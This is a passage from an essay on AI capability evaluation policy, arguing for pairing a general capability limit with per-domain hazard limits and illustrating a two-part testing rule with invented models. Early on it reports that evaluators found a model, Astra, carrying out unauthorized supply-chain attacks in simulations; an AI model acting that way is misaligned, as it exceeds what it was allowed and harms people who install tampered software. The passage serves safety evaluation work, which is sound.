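Measuring each known domain separately doesn't help with dangers that aren't on the list, including some that may not have a name yet. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when Mythos Preview arrived, although people had worried about AI hacking for years.

Some of these dangers come from what a model tends to do, so a test of its skill can miss them. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. AISI needed a new evaluation to measure how often a model attacks without being asked, because a cyber score only measures whether it can.

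The strongest argument for keeping a general measure is that limiting how much the general score rises also limits how many unknown dangers are likely to appear at once, even though the measure can't identify them. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 hazardous skills that nobody tests, and their gains vary around the general gain with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the general score rises by 2 points, we would expect about 0.5 of the 20 skills to rise by more than 12 points. If it rises by 8, we would expect about 4 to do so.

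A large general step is also a good reason for an open-ended search, in which testers look for any new capability instead of working through a list. Such a search is too expensive to repeat for every small update.

Kaplan, Larsen and colleagues, and Mowshowitz would all use pretraining loss alongside other measures, most of which are general. The same reasoning supports combining a general measure with domain scores, because each covers a weakness of the other.

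### A two-part rule

One way to combine them is to put a limit on the general score and a separate limit on each hazardous domain. Developers would measure every gain from the last model that went through full tests in that domain:

1. If the general score rises by more than 5 points, the developer runs full tests in every listed domain and an open-ended search for new dangers.
2. If a quick test shows a gain of more than 7 points in one hazardous domain, the developer runs deeper tests in that domain.
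3. If the quick tests in a domain are saturated, the developer treats that domain's limit as exceeded.

In each case, the developer waits for the results, or adds safeguards as if they were bad, before training the model further or giving it to more people. Three invented models show how this would work:

| Model | General gain | Cyber gain | Biology gain | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | None |
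| B | 2 | 12 | 1 | Deeper cyber tests |
| C | 8 | 4 | 3 | Full tests in every domain and an open-ended search |

A general limit alone would treat A and B the same, and domain limits alone would let C through.

The rule never compares cyber points with biology points, so it avoids the most serious part of Lewis's objection. But the 7-point limits are based on the size of the measurement error, not on how much harm a 7-point gain could do, and someone would still have to judge that harm for each domain. The deeper tests help with that judgment because their results are concrete, such as which networks B can break into and at what cost.

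The rule depends heavily on hard enough tests. If the cyber tests had been nearly saturated, B's jump might have looked like a gain of 1 or 2 points. The third part of the rule deals with this, but following it could be expensive. Virology scores have already flattened, so under a strict reading even A would need deeper biology tests, as would almost every new model until somebody wrote harder questions.

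Measurement error would cause some mistakes. With a standard error of 3 points in each domain, B's 12-point jump would exceed the limit about 95% of the time. If the error in the general score is 2 points, a model like A has about a 15% chance of failing at least one of the three checks by chance. That false-alarm rate seems acceptable if a failed check leads to more testing, but it would be too high for an automatic ban.

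The quick tests would have to be cheap enough to run with a large computing budget on several versions of each model, including the one for release. Each additional check adds a chance of a false alarm. Only models like B and C would get the expensive tests, but C might need a laboratory trial lasting two months or more. Its developer could apply stronger biology safeguards in the meantime, much as OpenAI applied stronger cyber safeguards while still assessing Astra.

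The rule would still miss a fourth model, D, that gained 2 points in general, 2 in cyber and 1 in biology, but 15 in a dangerous skill that nobody tests. The best way to catch a jump like D's may be to use the developer's own training records. A narrow jump is most likely to come from narrow training, and the developer knows which tasks it used. If it adds thousands of exercises in some new field, it can test that field before release, even if the field isn't on anyone's list of hazards. Outside auditors would need access to those records to check that the developer had tested the fields it trained on.
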